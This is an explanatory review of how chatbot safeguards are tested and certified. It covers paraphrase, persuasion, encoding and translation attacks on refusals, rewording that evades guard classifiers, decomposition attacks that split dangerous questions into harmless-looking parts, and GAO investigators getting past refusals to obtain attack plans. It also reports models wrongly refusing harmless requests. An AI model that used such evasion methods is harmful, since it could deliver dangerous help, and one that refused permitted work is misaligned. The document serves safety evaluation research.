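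A pooled rate can't be lower than the worst single rate, so a gap alone proves little. Five attempts also give a model more chances to fail than one. To check whether the extra attempts explained the result, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of every seed five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording, but none of the 370 seeds changed from safe to unsafe for either model. The new failures for these two models therefore came from the rewording, not from random variation in their replies. They didn't run this control on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. The control also doesn't cover models run with more randomness, where repetition alone can produce new failures.

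Pooling also accumulates the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, independently for each form, would make about 4% of safe seeds look newly unsafe after four rewordings. That is uncomfortably close to the 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human checks are fairly reassuring, though only one person did them. The judge agreed well with that person on 185 replies (a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and only slightly less well on the Chinese and mixed ones.

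Changes in meaning explain little of the result. The judge rated 92% to 94% of the translated and paraphrased prompts as keeping the seed's intent, compared with 82% of the indirect ones. When Zhou and colleagues counted only prompts that kept the intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pooled rate fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the reported rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same. However, the same judge rated both intent and harm, so its errors on the two could be related.

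To see whether rewording specifically weakens safeguards, they repeated the experiment with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public set of safe requests that can look dangerous. For 6% to 18% of these prompts, the models answered the original wording but refused another. Rewording therefore seems to make refusals less predictable in general. The harmful and harmless prompts covered different subjects, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

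The forms were also less varied than they look. Three of the four rewordings relied on the same translation software, which probably made their results more alike. The indirect version, which didn't use it, added 1.1 to 4.6 points of new failures by itself on the three models with reported figures. One form chosen at random revealed on average 53% of the seeds that failed in any of the five forms, and three forms revealed 85%. These figures don't show that three forms are enough, because a sixth form of a different kind could reveal failures that all five missed.

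All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and were no longer their developers' best when the study appeared, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The reason for testing each seed in several wordings is more likely to still apply, because even a safeguard that fails less often can fail on different seeds in different wordings.

### Balanced categories and 20 variants

SORRY-Bench, an older set, uses far more forms. Xie and colleagues began with 440 base prompts, ten in each of 44 categories. They had sorted prompts from ten earlier datasets by subject and found that a few subjects, such as fraud and sexual content, were heavily overrepresented. Self-harm had about a third as many prompts as the most common subjects. They balanced the categories because a failure in a neglected category can be just as serious as one in a common category. Narrow categories also let developers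 ignore subjects they permit, such as legal advice.

Balancing works well for a developer who wants a separate rate for each category and plans to apply its own weights. But with only ten prompts in a category, a model could refuse all ten and still have a true failure rate there as high as about 26%.

Xie and colleagues wrote every base prompt as a command to study style separately from subject. They then made 20 variants of each, using six writing styles, five kinds of persuasion, four encodings and five other languages, which added 8,800 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the style and persuasion variants, so the concern about safety-trained paraphrasers applies to more than half of the added prompts.

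SORRY-Bench tested the variants on eight models, all now old. Technical vocabulary raised the rate of harmful help for every model, by 8 to 19 points, while phrasing the request as a question lowered it slightly for most. Persuasion had much larger effects, up to 67 points. But a persuasive version adds reasons or claims that weren't in the seed, so it tests resistance to manipulation as well as to rewording. This probably explains much of the difference from the small average effects in Zhou and colleagues' newer study. The two studies agree where they overlap, on translation into Chinese, which raised GPT-4o's rate by about two points in SORRY-Bench and by less than one in the newer study.

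For some variants, a low rate of harmful help meant only that the model didn't understand the request. Most models answered encoded requests with nonsense, which the judge correctly counted as no help. Mistral 7B gave harmful help with 67% of the base prompts but only 9% of those in Malayalam, while Gemma 7B's rate rose from 18% to 73%. Testers should check that a model can answer harmless requests in each form before crediting its safeguards for a low rate, and repeat the test when a more capable model replaces it.

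### Contradictory refusals

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model refused some forms of a seed but not others, which an average refusal rate would not show. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 39% of the harmful seeds, and the two GPT models did it for 15% to 18%.

In a December 2025 study, Anonto and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky, and kept the paraphrases that passed their checks. Because the prompts were harmless, the study measures mistaken refusals and can't show whether rewording gets a model to give harmful help. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones, using its internal word representations, predicted probabilities and uncertainty.

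Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often but have very different boundaries between what they accept and refuse.

That may be true, but the contrast depends heavily on a cutoff. A refusal counted as seriously inconsistent if it scored at least 0.75. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, so a modest difference in averages became a hundredfold difference in rates. The nearest accepted prompts could also come from other seeds and ask for something else. Anonto and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", a method that agreed poorly with human graders in SORRY-Bench. Zhou and colleagues' simple count of mixed verdicts is easier to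 interpret.

### Rewording outputs

All these experiments reworded requests to see whether the model still refused. A tester can also reword outputs to see whether a filter still recognises harmful text. In the tax-fraud example, the tester would reword the five-point plan. For a certificate, adding outputs to the set can raise the proved bound but never lower it.

In November 2025, Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrases on six guard models, which are separate models that score text for safety. They used a small language model to reword responses and recorded whether any paraphrase changed the guard's rating from safe to unsafe or the reverse. This happened to between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard, but to under 1% of those it had confidently rated safe.

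The first result is only tentative evidence that harmful text can often pass a filter after light editing. Several of the rates are round figures, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so that group may have contained few responses. The paraphraser may also have made some of the text less harmful, in which case the guard's new verdict was correct, and the check on meaning was too weak to rule this out. As with pooled failures, a response counted as a flip if the verdict changed for any one of its paraphrases, so more paraphrases would have produced more flips.

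The refusals that Pinneri and Louizos wrote and checked by hand provide stronger evidence that guards respond to surface wording. For two harmless refusals, one guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, low enough to be classified as unsafe.

They then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score, which cut flips by about 58% on average. Training towards the average score pushed the guards' scores towards "safe". This reduced flips, since a guard that rates everything safe never changes its verdict, but it made the guards less accurate. A more cautious target also reduced flips, and it raised accuracy on a separate test by about 2.5% on average. Even then, when the paraphrases used unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon, three of the six guards changed their verdicts more often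 after training than before on text they had confidently rated safe.

### Why 4,000 prompts can count as 488

A set with 400 seeds in ten forms has 4,000 prompts, but they don't provide 4,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a model refuses a request for a tax-fraud plan in one wording, it will probably refuse the next wording too. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. For n seeds in m forms each, the effective sample size is

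nm / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between results for different forms of the same seed. Every prompt counts as an independent observation if r is 0, and the extra forms add no information if r is 1. With 400 seeds, ten forms of each and r = 0.8, the effective sample size is 4,000 / 8.2, or about 488.

More forms would hardly help, because the effective size approaches n/r as m grows, and n/r is 500 in this example. A million paraphrases of the 400 seeds would therefore add less to the effective size than 101 new seeds in one wording each.

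The difference can change what a developer may claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should shift belief between two possible harm rates, provided the trials are approximately independent. If the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, Kaur's formula implies that 4,000 independent prompts without a failure would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 7.4. With 488 prompts, the factor is about 1.3, which is very weak evidence. Kish's correction concerns the precision of an average, so applying it to a test with no failures is only approximate, but the two factors would still differ substantially even if the approximation were quite inaccurate.

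The value of r depends on the model and the forms. Assuming every form is equally difficult, a rough calculation from the failure rates in Zhou and colleagues' study gives about 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 0.3, the 4,000 prompts would count as about 1,080 independent ones. Simple rewordings of one sentence would probably be more correlated than the five forms in that study. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, the correlation among questions generated from the same rule was about 0.9. With about 45 questions per rule, the whole test counted as only about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

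Testers can avoid estimating r by treating each seed and all its forms as one unit when they calculate the margin of error. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for another kind of test, grouping each prompt with its paraphrases and every repeated reply. In one measurement, this grouped 195 prompts into 75 units.

A low correlation makes paraphrases more useful for estimating a rate and for finding failures, but it doesn't widen the range of harms in the set. Xie and colleagues' 8,800 variants cover the same 44 categories as their 440 base prompts, and those categories came from ten earlier datasets. Rewording tests safeguards only on harms that someone has already listed, because the intent check rejects any rewording that asks for something different. If a paraphraser turned a question about sick notes into one about feigning symptoms for opioids,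 a careful tester would remove it. It would be better to show such rejects to a person, who could add the useful ones to the base set.

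## Mathematical guarantees: what a certificate over a finite set proves

An attacker can always try a wording that the tester didn't. Emde and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. The tester therefore doesn't have to choose any prompts, but someone still has to choose examples of what the system might write.

### Atomic and domain certificates

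Write L(y|x) for the probability that a system answers the prompt x with exactly the text y. The system has an atomic certificate for y, with bound ε_y, if

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

The bound holds for every prompt, including prompts that an attacker has spent months refining. If the bound for a particular tax-fraud plan is one in a billion, no prompt can make the chatbot produce that exact plan more than once in a billion replies on average.

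A domain certificate applies one bound, ε, to every text in the forbidden set F:

L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every text y in F.

The smallest valid ε is the largest of the atomic bounds. In practice, Emde and colleagues calculate ε over the finite stand-in for F and treat the result as an approximation.

Any language model has a certificate with ε = 1, since no probability is higher than 1. For an ordinary model, nobody can prove a much smaller ε, because some prompt (perhaps a simple instruction to repeat a text) might make almost any reply nearly certain. The deployer has to change the system to get a useful certificate.

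### How VALID works

VALID, the method Emde and colleagues propose, adds a second language model called the guide, which is trained only on text in the target domain. In the medical experiment, this was about 200,000 medical questions and answers, along with some of the main model's medical answers. The guide had 184 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the main model. A model this small generates poor text, but it only needs to assign much higher probability to medical text than to other text. It scores the reply without the prompt as input.

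VALID handles each request in four steps:

1. The main model proposes a reply y.
2. VALID counts the reply's tokens, the words or parts of words that the model writes one at a time. Call this number N. It also calculates the reply's probability under the main model, L(y|x), and under the guide, G(y).
3. It accepts the reply if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN. The deployer chooses k, which limits how much more probable the reply may be under the main model than under the guide, per token.
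4. If the reply fails this check, the main model proposes another. After T failures, VALID abstains.

The bound follows from step 3. The condition there is the same as L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). Take any text and any prompt. If the condition fails, VALID never returns the text. If it holds, the main model proposes the text with probability L(y|x) in each round, which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T rounds, so the probability M(y|x) that the whole system returns the text satisfies

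M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, so the bound holds for all prompts. It doesn't contain the main model either, so the bound would stay the same if the deployer switched to a more capable model, or unknowingly to one that someone had tampered with, as long as VALID could read the new model's true probabilities.

This makes the system harder to attack. An attack on an ordinary chatbot tries to make the forbidden reply as likely as possible, but doing that here raises the ratio in step 3, so VALID rejects the reply. To get past this check, the attacker has to keep the reply so improbable that the main model will rarely write it.

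For example, suppose k = 5, T = 1 and the guide gives each token of a tax-fraud plan a probability of 2^-8. A 20-token plan has a guide probability of 2^-160, so its bound is 2^100 × 2^-160 = 2^-60, or about one in a billion billion. A four-token tip such as "Say it was cash" (if each word is one token) has a bound of 2^20 × 2^-32 = 2^-12, or one in 4,096.

Each extra token in this example divides the bound by eight. If the guide gave each token a probability above 2^-5, each extra token would raise the bound, which would be above 1 and therefore useless. The deployer wants this for ordinary medical answers, because VALID shouldn't restrict them. But advice on feigning symptoms to get opioids also reads like medical text, so its bound could be useless too.

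### Every prompt, but only the listed outputs

VALID's formula applies to every text, but the deployer can calculate the bound only for texts they have. An unlisted tax-fraud plan has its own bound, which may be much higher than the reported ε. The theorem covers all prompts, but applying the reported ε to forbidden texts outside the list is extrapolation.

A certificate over a list can mean very little. A filter that blocked only exact copies of the listed texts would earn a perfect domain certificate for that list, with ε = 0 for every prompt, but would let through a listed plan with one word changed. VALID should do much better, because a guide trained on medicine tends to give low probabilities to other subjects in general, but this is an observation about guides' behavior that the theorem doesn't prove.

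The certificate also gives deployers a reason to keep the list short, because the reported ε is a maximum, which another example can raise but never lower. If a list of 1,000 long plans has a maximum of 2^-60, adding the four-token tip raises it to 2^-12. The system is no less safe than before, and the new figure includes a risk that the old one left out. A deployer who needs a fixed ε can lower k to compensate, but VALID will then reject more good medical answers.

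When red teamers find a new harmful text, though, the deployer can calculate its bound directly instead of trying thousands of prompts that might produce it.

### Many wordings of one plan

A certificate bounds the probability of each exact text separately, but someone who wants to commit tax fraud doesn't care about the exact wording. Their chance of getting a usable plan is the sum of the probabilities of all the usable plans. Suppose a plan has 2^70 rewordings, each with a bound of 2^-60. The bounds add up to 2^10, or 1,024, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For a 20-token text, 2^70 rewordings means an average of about 11 choices for each token. That is a lot for one plan, but the forbidden set also includes every other scheme.

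The chatbot could satisfy every atomic certificate and still help with tax fraud every time. Suppose a prompt makes the main model certain to write a tax-fraud plan, but equally likely to use any of the 2^70 wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 2^-70 under the main model and 2^-160 under the guide. The ratio is 2^90, which is within the limit of 2^100. VALID therefore accepts whichever plan the model writes, and the attacker gets one on every request, although no single wording has a probability above 2^-60.

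Real models usually concentrate on fewer wordings, which would raise the ratio and make VALID reject more of the plans. VALID might well stop this attack in practice, but the deployer would have to test that because the certificate can't establish it.

Emde and colleagues explain that adding up the bounds would limit the total probability of forbidden text, but that the forbidden set is too large and too hard to describe for anyone to do this. The formula does show what such a guarantee would require. For texts of length N, the bounds sum to 2^(kN) × T times the guide's total probability of writing any forbidden text of that length. In the example, that probability is only 2^-90, which is still too high for such a guarantee.

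The same distinction affects the example that Emde and colleagues use to explain what a bound means. They suggest an ε of about 10^-9 for a system that handles ten requests a second and whose deployer can tolerate one response from the out-of-domain dataset per year. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so any single text with this bound would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, even if every request were an attack.

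This works for one text, but if the dataset has 1,000 texts, each with a bound of 10^-9, the certificate allows up to about 315 such responses a year. To limit the total to one a year, the deployer would need an ε of about 3 × 10^-12. The deployer could also add up the individual bounds, which is easy for a finite list and avoids treating every text as if it had the worst bound. Either way, the limit would apply only to the exact wording of those 1,000 texts.

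### How VALID performed

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They chose k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain texts. In all three settings, 95% of the out-of-domain texts then had bounds below 10^-10.

The domain certificate depends on the worst text, which may be among the other 5%. In the medical setting, lowering the bound for every text in the dataset to 10^-5 meant wrongly rejecting about 15% of good answers. A looser filter gives looser bounds, so when VALID rejected only 10%, the worst text's bound must have been above 10^-5, at least 100,000 times higher than the bounds for most of the set. Even with a bound of 10^-5, an attacker who sent ten requests a second could get one listed text about 3,150 times a year.

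Emde and colleagues also measured how much the certificates reduced usefulness, using PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right answer and VALID accepted a written-out version of it. Accuracy was 73.4% with no certificate, 66.7% at ε = 10^-5 and 47.7% at 10^-10. The guide was trained on the same collection. On medical questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, accuracy was only 37.1% at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10^-10. They attribute this to differences between the exam questions and the guide's training text. A health service would have the same problem if its patients wrote differently from the medical researchers whose text the guide was trained on.

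Allowing more attempts recovers some of the lost usefulness. Raising T from 1 to 5 roughly halved the rate of false rejections and made the bound five times higher, which is worthwhile when the bounds are many orders of magnitude below 1.

None of these tests used examples of harmful misuse. The texts standing in for it included general trivia in the medical experiment, film reviews, an old Bible and newsgroup posts. A deployer who chose forbidden texts by whether an adversary would want them or whether they could hurt anyone would include few of these. The experiments are good evidence that VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject, but nobody measured the bound for a text such as a long tax-fraud plan. That bound could well be as low as a film review's, because the plan may be just as foreign to a medical guide.

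The choice of texts also affected the maximum. In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues concentrated on answers of at least ten tokens, because a short one such as "10 million people every year" could also be about a disease. This is reasonable for a test of off-topic answers, but it removes the texts whose bounds are likely to be loosest. In the news experiment, the highest probabilities came from junk such as a repeated place name, so the researchers reported the 99.99th percentile as the maximum. Although the junk was harmless, this percentile doesn't bound the probability of every text in the set.

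They also calculated bounds for replies that the main model wrote itself, as it would in use. With a false rejection rate of 10%, the median bound was 10^33 times lower than the reply's ordinary probability. But for a tenth of the replies, the bound was at least 10^8 times higher than the ordinary probability. Such a bound might still limit an attacker, but it is not evidence that VALID improves on the model's ordinary behaviour.

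The proof is possible because the guide doesn't see the prompt, but this also causes errors. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. VALID might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. They also warn that a small guide often can't distinguish a true statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so VALID can probably keep a model's advice on topic but not make it good.

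### Training the guide on forbidden examples

VALID's guide is trained only on in-domain text, which is often scarce in specialised domains. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a model pretrained on general language. That model would be a poor guide by itself, because it also assigns fairly high probability to tax advice and film reviews. The paper's method, PRISM, therefore trains it on about 20,000 medical texts and about 20,000 others to score the medical ones higher. The other texts came from general trivia, real ChatGPT conversations and a collection written by a language model.

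Two of the four methods tested for training the guide worked best. PRISM-GA raises the probability of medical text and lowers the probability of other text. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each reply a single score for how medical it is. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, in percent, at different certificate strengths.

| Method and source of the result | No certificate | ε = 10^-5 | ε = 10^-10 |
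|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, Emde and colleagues | 73.4 | 66.7 | 47.7 |
| VALID, Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 31.8 | 0.4 |
| PRISM-GA, Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| PRISM-BC, Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

The two sets of results for VALID differ greatly, even though Zhang and colleagues used the guide released with the original work. They don't state which out-of-domain texts they certified against, but a different list could explain the gap. If their list contained even one text to which the guide assigned a fairly high probability, k would have to fall for the whole system, and VALID would reject many more good answers.

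Another of their experiments, on 1,000 non-medical conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, supports this explanation. To get any bound below 1 on this set, VALID had to reject more than half of the genuine medical answers. On the original trivia, it had reached a bound of 10^-5 while rejecting about 15%. A certificate over one list of off-topic texts can therefore be a poor guide to another list, even when both are harmless.

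PRISM trains on some of the forbidden examples, which makes the choice of test examples more delicate. The theorem still holds, since the proof works for any guide that ignores the prompt. But training lowers the scores of those texts, so a low maximum over them may show only that the training worked. Holding back some texts from each source for testing helps, but texts from other sources make a better test because the held-back texts still share a style and a range of subjects with the training texts.

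Zhang and colleagues did this with LMSYS-Chat and a second collection of real conversations, WildChat. PRISM-BC's F1 score for identifying off-topic replies was 0.994 on both, compared with 0.916 and 0.968 for the original VALID guide. PRISM therefore seems to have learned something general about off-topic conversation. A developer applying the same method to misuse would also have to check for overlap between supposedly separate sets, such as AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

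Text that looks medical is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to medical questions and had a model write convincing explanations for the false answers. The best method, PRISM-BC, distinguished false answers from true ones with an F1 score of only 0.799, compared with 0.637 for the original VALID guide. When they disguised mathematics problems as medical stories, PRISM-BC detected every one. The original guide couldn't give any bound below 1 unless it rejected at least 30% of genuine medical answers. These results suggest that disguised requests can be a problem for VALID even when the underlying subject is not medical.

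PRISM-BC's very small loss of accuracy also calls for some caution, because its guide gives a classifier's score instead of a probability. The bound for each text still holds, since the proof needs only a positive score that doesn't depend on the prompt. But unlike probabilities, a classifier's scores don't add up to 1 over all possible texts. Billions of rewordings could each get the same score, so PRISM-BC's bounds are even less useful for limiting the total chance of a tax-fraud plan.

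### Bounds from repeated sampling

A tester who can't read a model's probabilities can still get a bound by sampling. If the health service draws 300 requests independently from a fixed pool, sends each one once and gets no harmful replies, the 3/n rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The exact limit is the rate p at which (1 − p)^300, the chance of such a result, is 5%:

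p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

Unlike VALID, this kind of limit covers the total chance of harm without a list of forbidden texts, because the judge counts any harmful reply, in any wording. But it applies only to requests drawn from that pool in that way, and an attacker can choose a request that is missing from the pool or very unlikely to be drawn. The limit is also much weaker, since getting it down to 10^-9 would take about three billion draws without a failure. And 300 requests that reword the same few would count as fewer than 300 independent draws.

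Small samples can give very wide bounds on a model's chance of replying safely. *Lumos* (2025) tested two small models on ten prompts, with 50 randomly sampled attacks for each prompt. On one prompt, the bounds for Llama-3.2-3B were 4% and 95%. On three of the prompts, Qwen3-4B's chance of a safe reply was at most 21%, so even wide bounds can show that a model is unsafe.

Bounds from one set of questions may not carry over to another, even when nobody is attacking the model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studied systems that answer a question only when they are confident enough. Reusing thresholds from one set of open questions on another left the system unable to answer any of the new questions within the guarantee. In a different pair of question sets, 25 labelled examples from the new set were too few to certify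 an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, even if the system made no mistakes, because the formula above then gives an upper bound of about 11%.

### Proving that harm is possible

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) uses ordinary samples, as in the 300-draw example, to calculate an upper limit on the chance of a harmful reply to a single prompt. Its formula is slightly more cautious because it allows for errors in both directions, and would give a limit of 1.2% in that example instead of 1.0%.

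Their main contribution is a lower limit on the chance of harm that requires no confidence level. A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible replies form a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a path is the product of the token probabilities along it. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful replies, using patterns in the model's internal states to decide where to look first. When they find a harmful path, they stop there and add its probability to a running total. The total can't be higher than the true chance of harm, because it includes only harmful replies that the model can produce. If the search misses many of these replies, the limit is less useful but still correct.

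For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, a computation using only 1,000 tokens gave a lower limit of about 6 × 10^-7 on the probability of a harmful reply. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave an upper limit of about 5%. The true rate could therefore lie anywhere between two limits that are nearly five orders of magnitude apart. But at ten requests a second, even the lower limit would mean about 190 harmful replies a year if every request were this one. A deployer who can tolerate only one a year would know that the model isn't good enough for that prompt.

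These limits depend on the definition of harm as well as on the prompt. In most of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful once it contained any term from a short list, whatever came next. This rule would flag a warning that mentioned a listed substance and miss a dangerous answer that avoided the terms. The method could use a better judge, but the limits would still apply to what that judge flags. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the work from single prompts to distributions of prompts.

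### C-SafeGen

A deployer usually wants a limit that covers many requests at once. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2025) calculates one from a calibration sample, a set of requests used to measure risk before deployment. As the model writes a reply, after each claim, such as a sentence, a guard model checks whether the text so far is safe. If it isn't, the system goes back and writes the claim again.

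The guard model also supplies the measure of risk, which is 1 minus the probability it assigns to "safe". Kang and colleagues average this risk over the calibration sample and use two standard inequalities to calculate an upper limit. When the sample's average risk is zero, one of these inequalities reduces to the formula for draws without a failure. With JailbreakBench's 100 requests as the calibration sample, the limit would then be about 3% at 95% confidence.

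They tested the system on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with automatically generated additions that made the requests harder to refuse. It had the lowest risk of the six methods they compared. In a separate test, the measured risk stayed below the 10% target at every setting they tried. This is useful evidence about the system's performance on those sets, but a limit of 10% is far higher than the 10^-9 that Emde and colleagues discuss.

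The proof limits the average risk across requests, although the theorem's wording suggests a limit on the risk of each one. An average risk of 1% could mean that one request in every hundred always gets harmful help. An attacker who found such a request could use it as often as they liked.

The choice of guard model matters even more, because in the standard setup the same guard filters the replies and measures their risk. If the guard classifies advice on feigning symptoms as ordinary medical information, the system leaves the advice in the reply and the calibration records almost no risk. The calculated risk limit could then be very low even if the chatbot gave this advice every time. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the guard's quality and coverage, and that new user requests or attacks could undermine it after deployment.

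### Certifying a region around known examples

These methods don't show what happens to texts that resemble the known examples but aren't among them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to cover such texts in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a study of guard classifiers, which block a text if its harmfulness score is above a threshold. Just before giving its score, a classifier represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, much like an embedding. These numbers define a point in a space with many dimensions. They drew boxes around the points for 10,000 known toxic texts from the public dataset ToxiGen and asked whether the classifier would score every point inside above the threshold.

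They could answer this exactly. The last step of the classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score that rises with the total. If the i-th number ranges from l_i to u_i inside the box and has weight w_i, the lowest total is

z_min = Σ min(w_i × l_i, w_i × u_i) + b,

where b is a constant. If the score at this worst point is above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box. Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers that they had trained themselves, using BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through.

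This is weaker evidence of a safety problem than it sounds. A box around scattered points contains a lot of empty space, so the worst point may not correspond to any text, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert it back into words to check. A single box for the Llama classifier also contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing, while the one for GPT-2 took in many harmless texts. A classifier that correctly let one of those harmless texts through would fail the test.

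They also tried a less strict approach, fitting bell-shaped distributions to the same points and calculating how likely the classifier was to block a point drawn from them. At the threshold that best separated harmful from harmless texts, the certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a much more cautious threshold. This approach avoids the empty corners of the boxes, but it assumes that the fitted distributions describe harmful texts well.

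Both approaches can include rewordings that nobody wrote down, which is an advantage over a list of exact texts. But the 10,000 examples, all toxic language, still determine where the region lies. A politely worded tax-fraud plan could lie far outside it, so a classifier could have a perfect certificate for the whole region and still let the plan through.

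## Real misuse and covert tests: cases the test sets leave out

Certificates, like tests, depend on examples that someone thought of. People who misuse a released system haven't seen those examples, and watching what they do can reveal kinds of misuse that the examples leave out. Investigators can also pose as such people to see how much misuse the system allows.

### Four covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used AI platforms. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned each platform to one of them. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that someone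 could use to plan and carry out an attack. All four suggested a method and specific locations, two gave an exact date and time, and each took less than 12 hours.

GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. One expert was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). "Viable" is therefore an informed judgement about plans that nobody carried out. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, investigators would have to compare these results with those of a similar team working without AI.

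The investigators triggered safeguards such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions on all four platforms, but got past them with common techniques. A test that stopped at the first refusal might have passed all four. Test sets such as FORTRESS already cover explosives and terrorism, but most test sets leave out the hours of persistence the investigators put in, since about two-thirds of safety benchmarks use single exchanges.

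GAO's four successes prove that these safeguards could fail against a determined team. They can't show how often real attackers succeed, because GAO picked the scenarios for their seriousness and its own staff did the work. Four successes in four independent draws from a population of attempts would put the success rate in that population above about 47%, with 95% confidence, but GAO's tests were not drawn from any such population.

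GAO's tests can't be used to rank the platforms either. GAO tested each platform on one scenario, and ABC News reports that GAO ran each test once and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. The tests also predate newer models such as Claude Fable 5.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Someone can also get help with a harmful project without making a request that looks harmful. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that people had used its models at each step of applying for jobs under false pretences. A fraudster's request for a cover letter looks just like an honest applicant's. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that tests built from openly harmful prompts miss a common pattern of misuse.

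They find two faults in existing sets. Some are too easy. Most of the models they tried, including fairly weak ones that anyone can download, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench. An attacker who can get the answer from one of those weak models doesn't need to trick a better-guarded one. Other sets are difficult enough, but models rarely refuse to answer their questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, so those questions can't test whether an attacker gets round the models' safeguards.

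Brown and colleagues wanted to measure what the stronger model adds. For a set of harmful tasks T, they define misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone.

To build a suitable set, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on its answer, which left 4,042, and then only if a safety-trained Claude model refused it, which left 1,227. Finally, they removed questions that weak models could answer, leaving only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The table shows the percentage of the biology questions answered correctly. In the last column, the attacker split each question into harmless-looking parts and had a weak model combine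 the answers.

| Model | Asked directly | Best other attack | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly everything else. It helped much less against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. On ordinary WMDP questions, which the model was willing to answer, splitting did worse than asking directly. This suggests that the gains came from avoiding refusals, not from the extra computation.

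The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5's direct score is lower than guessing would give. If the questions have four options, as in WMDP, a weak model that guesses would average 25%, and the uplift over that is about 26 percentage points. Because there are only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points when used to estimate performance on other questions of this kind. The answers counted as correct are those on which models agreed, and biologists had not checked them.

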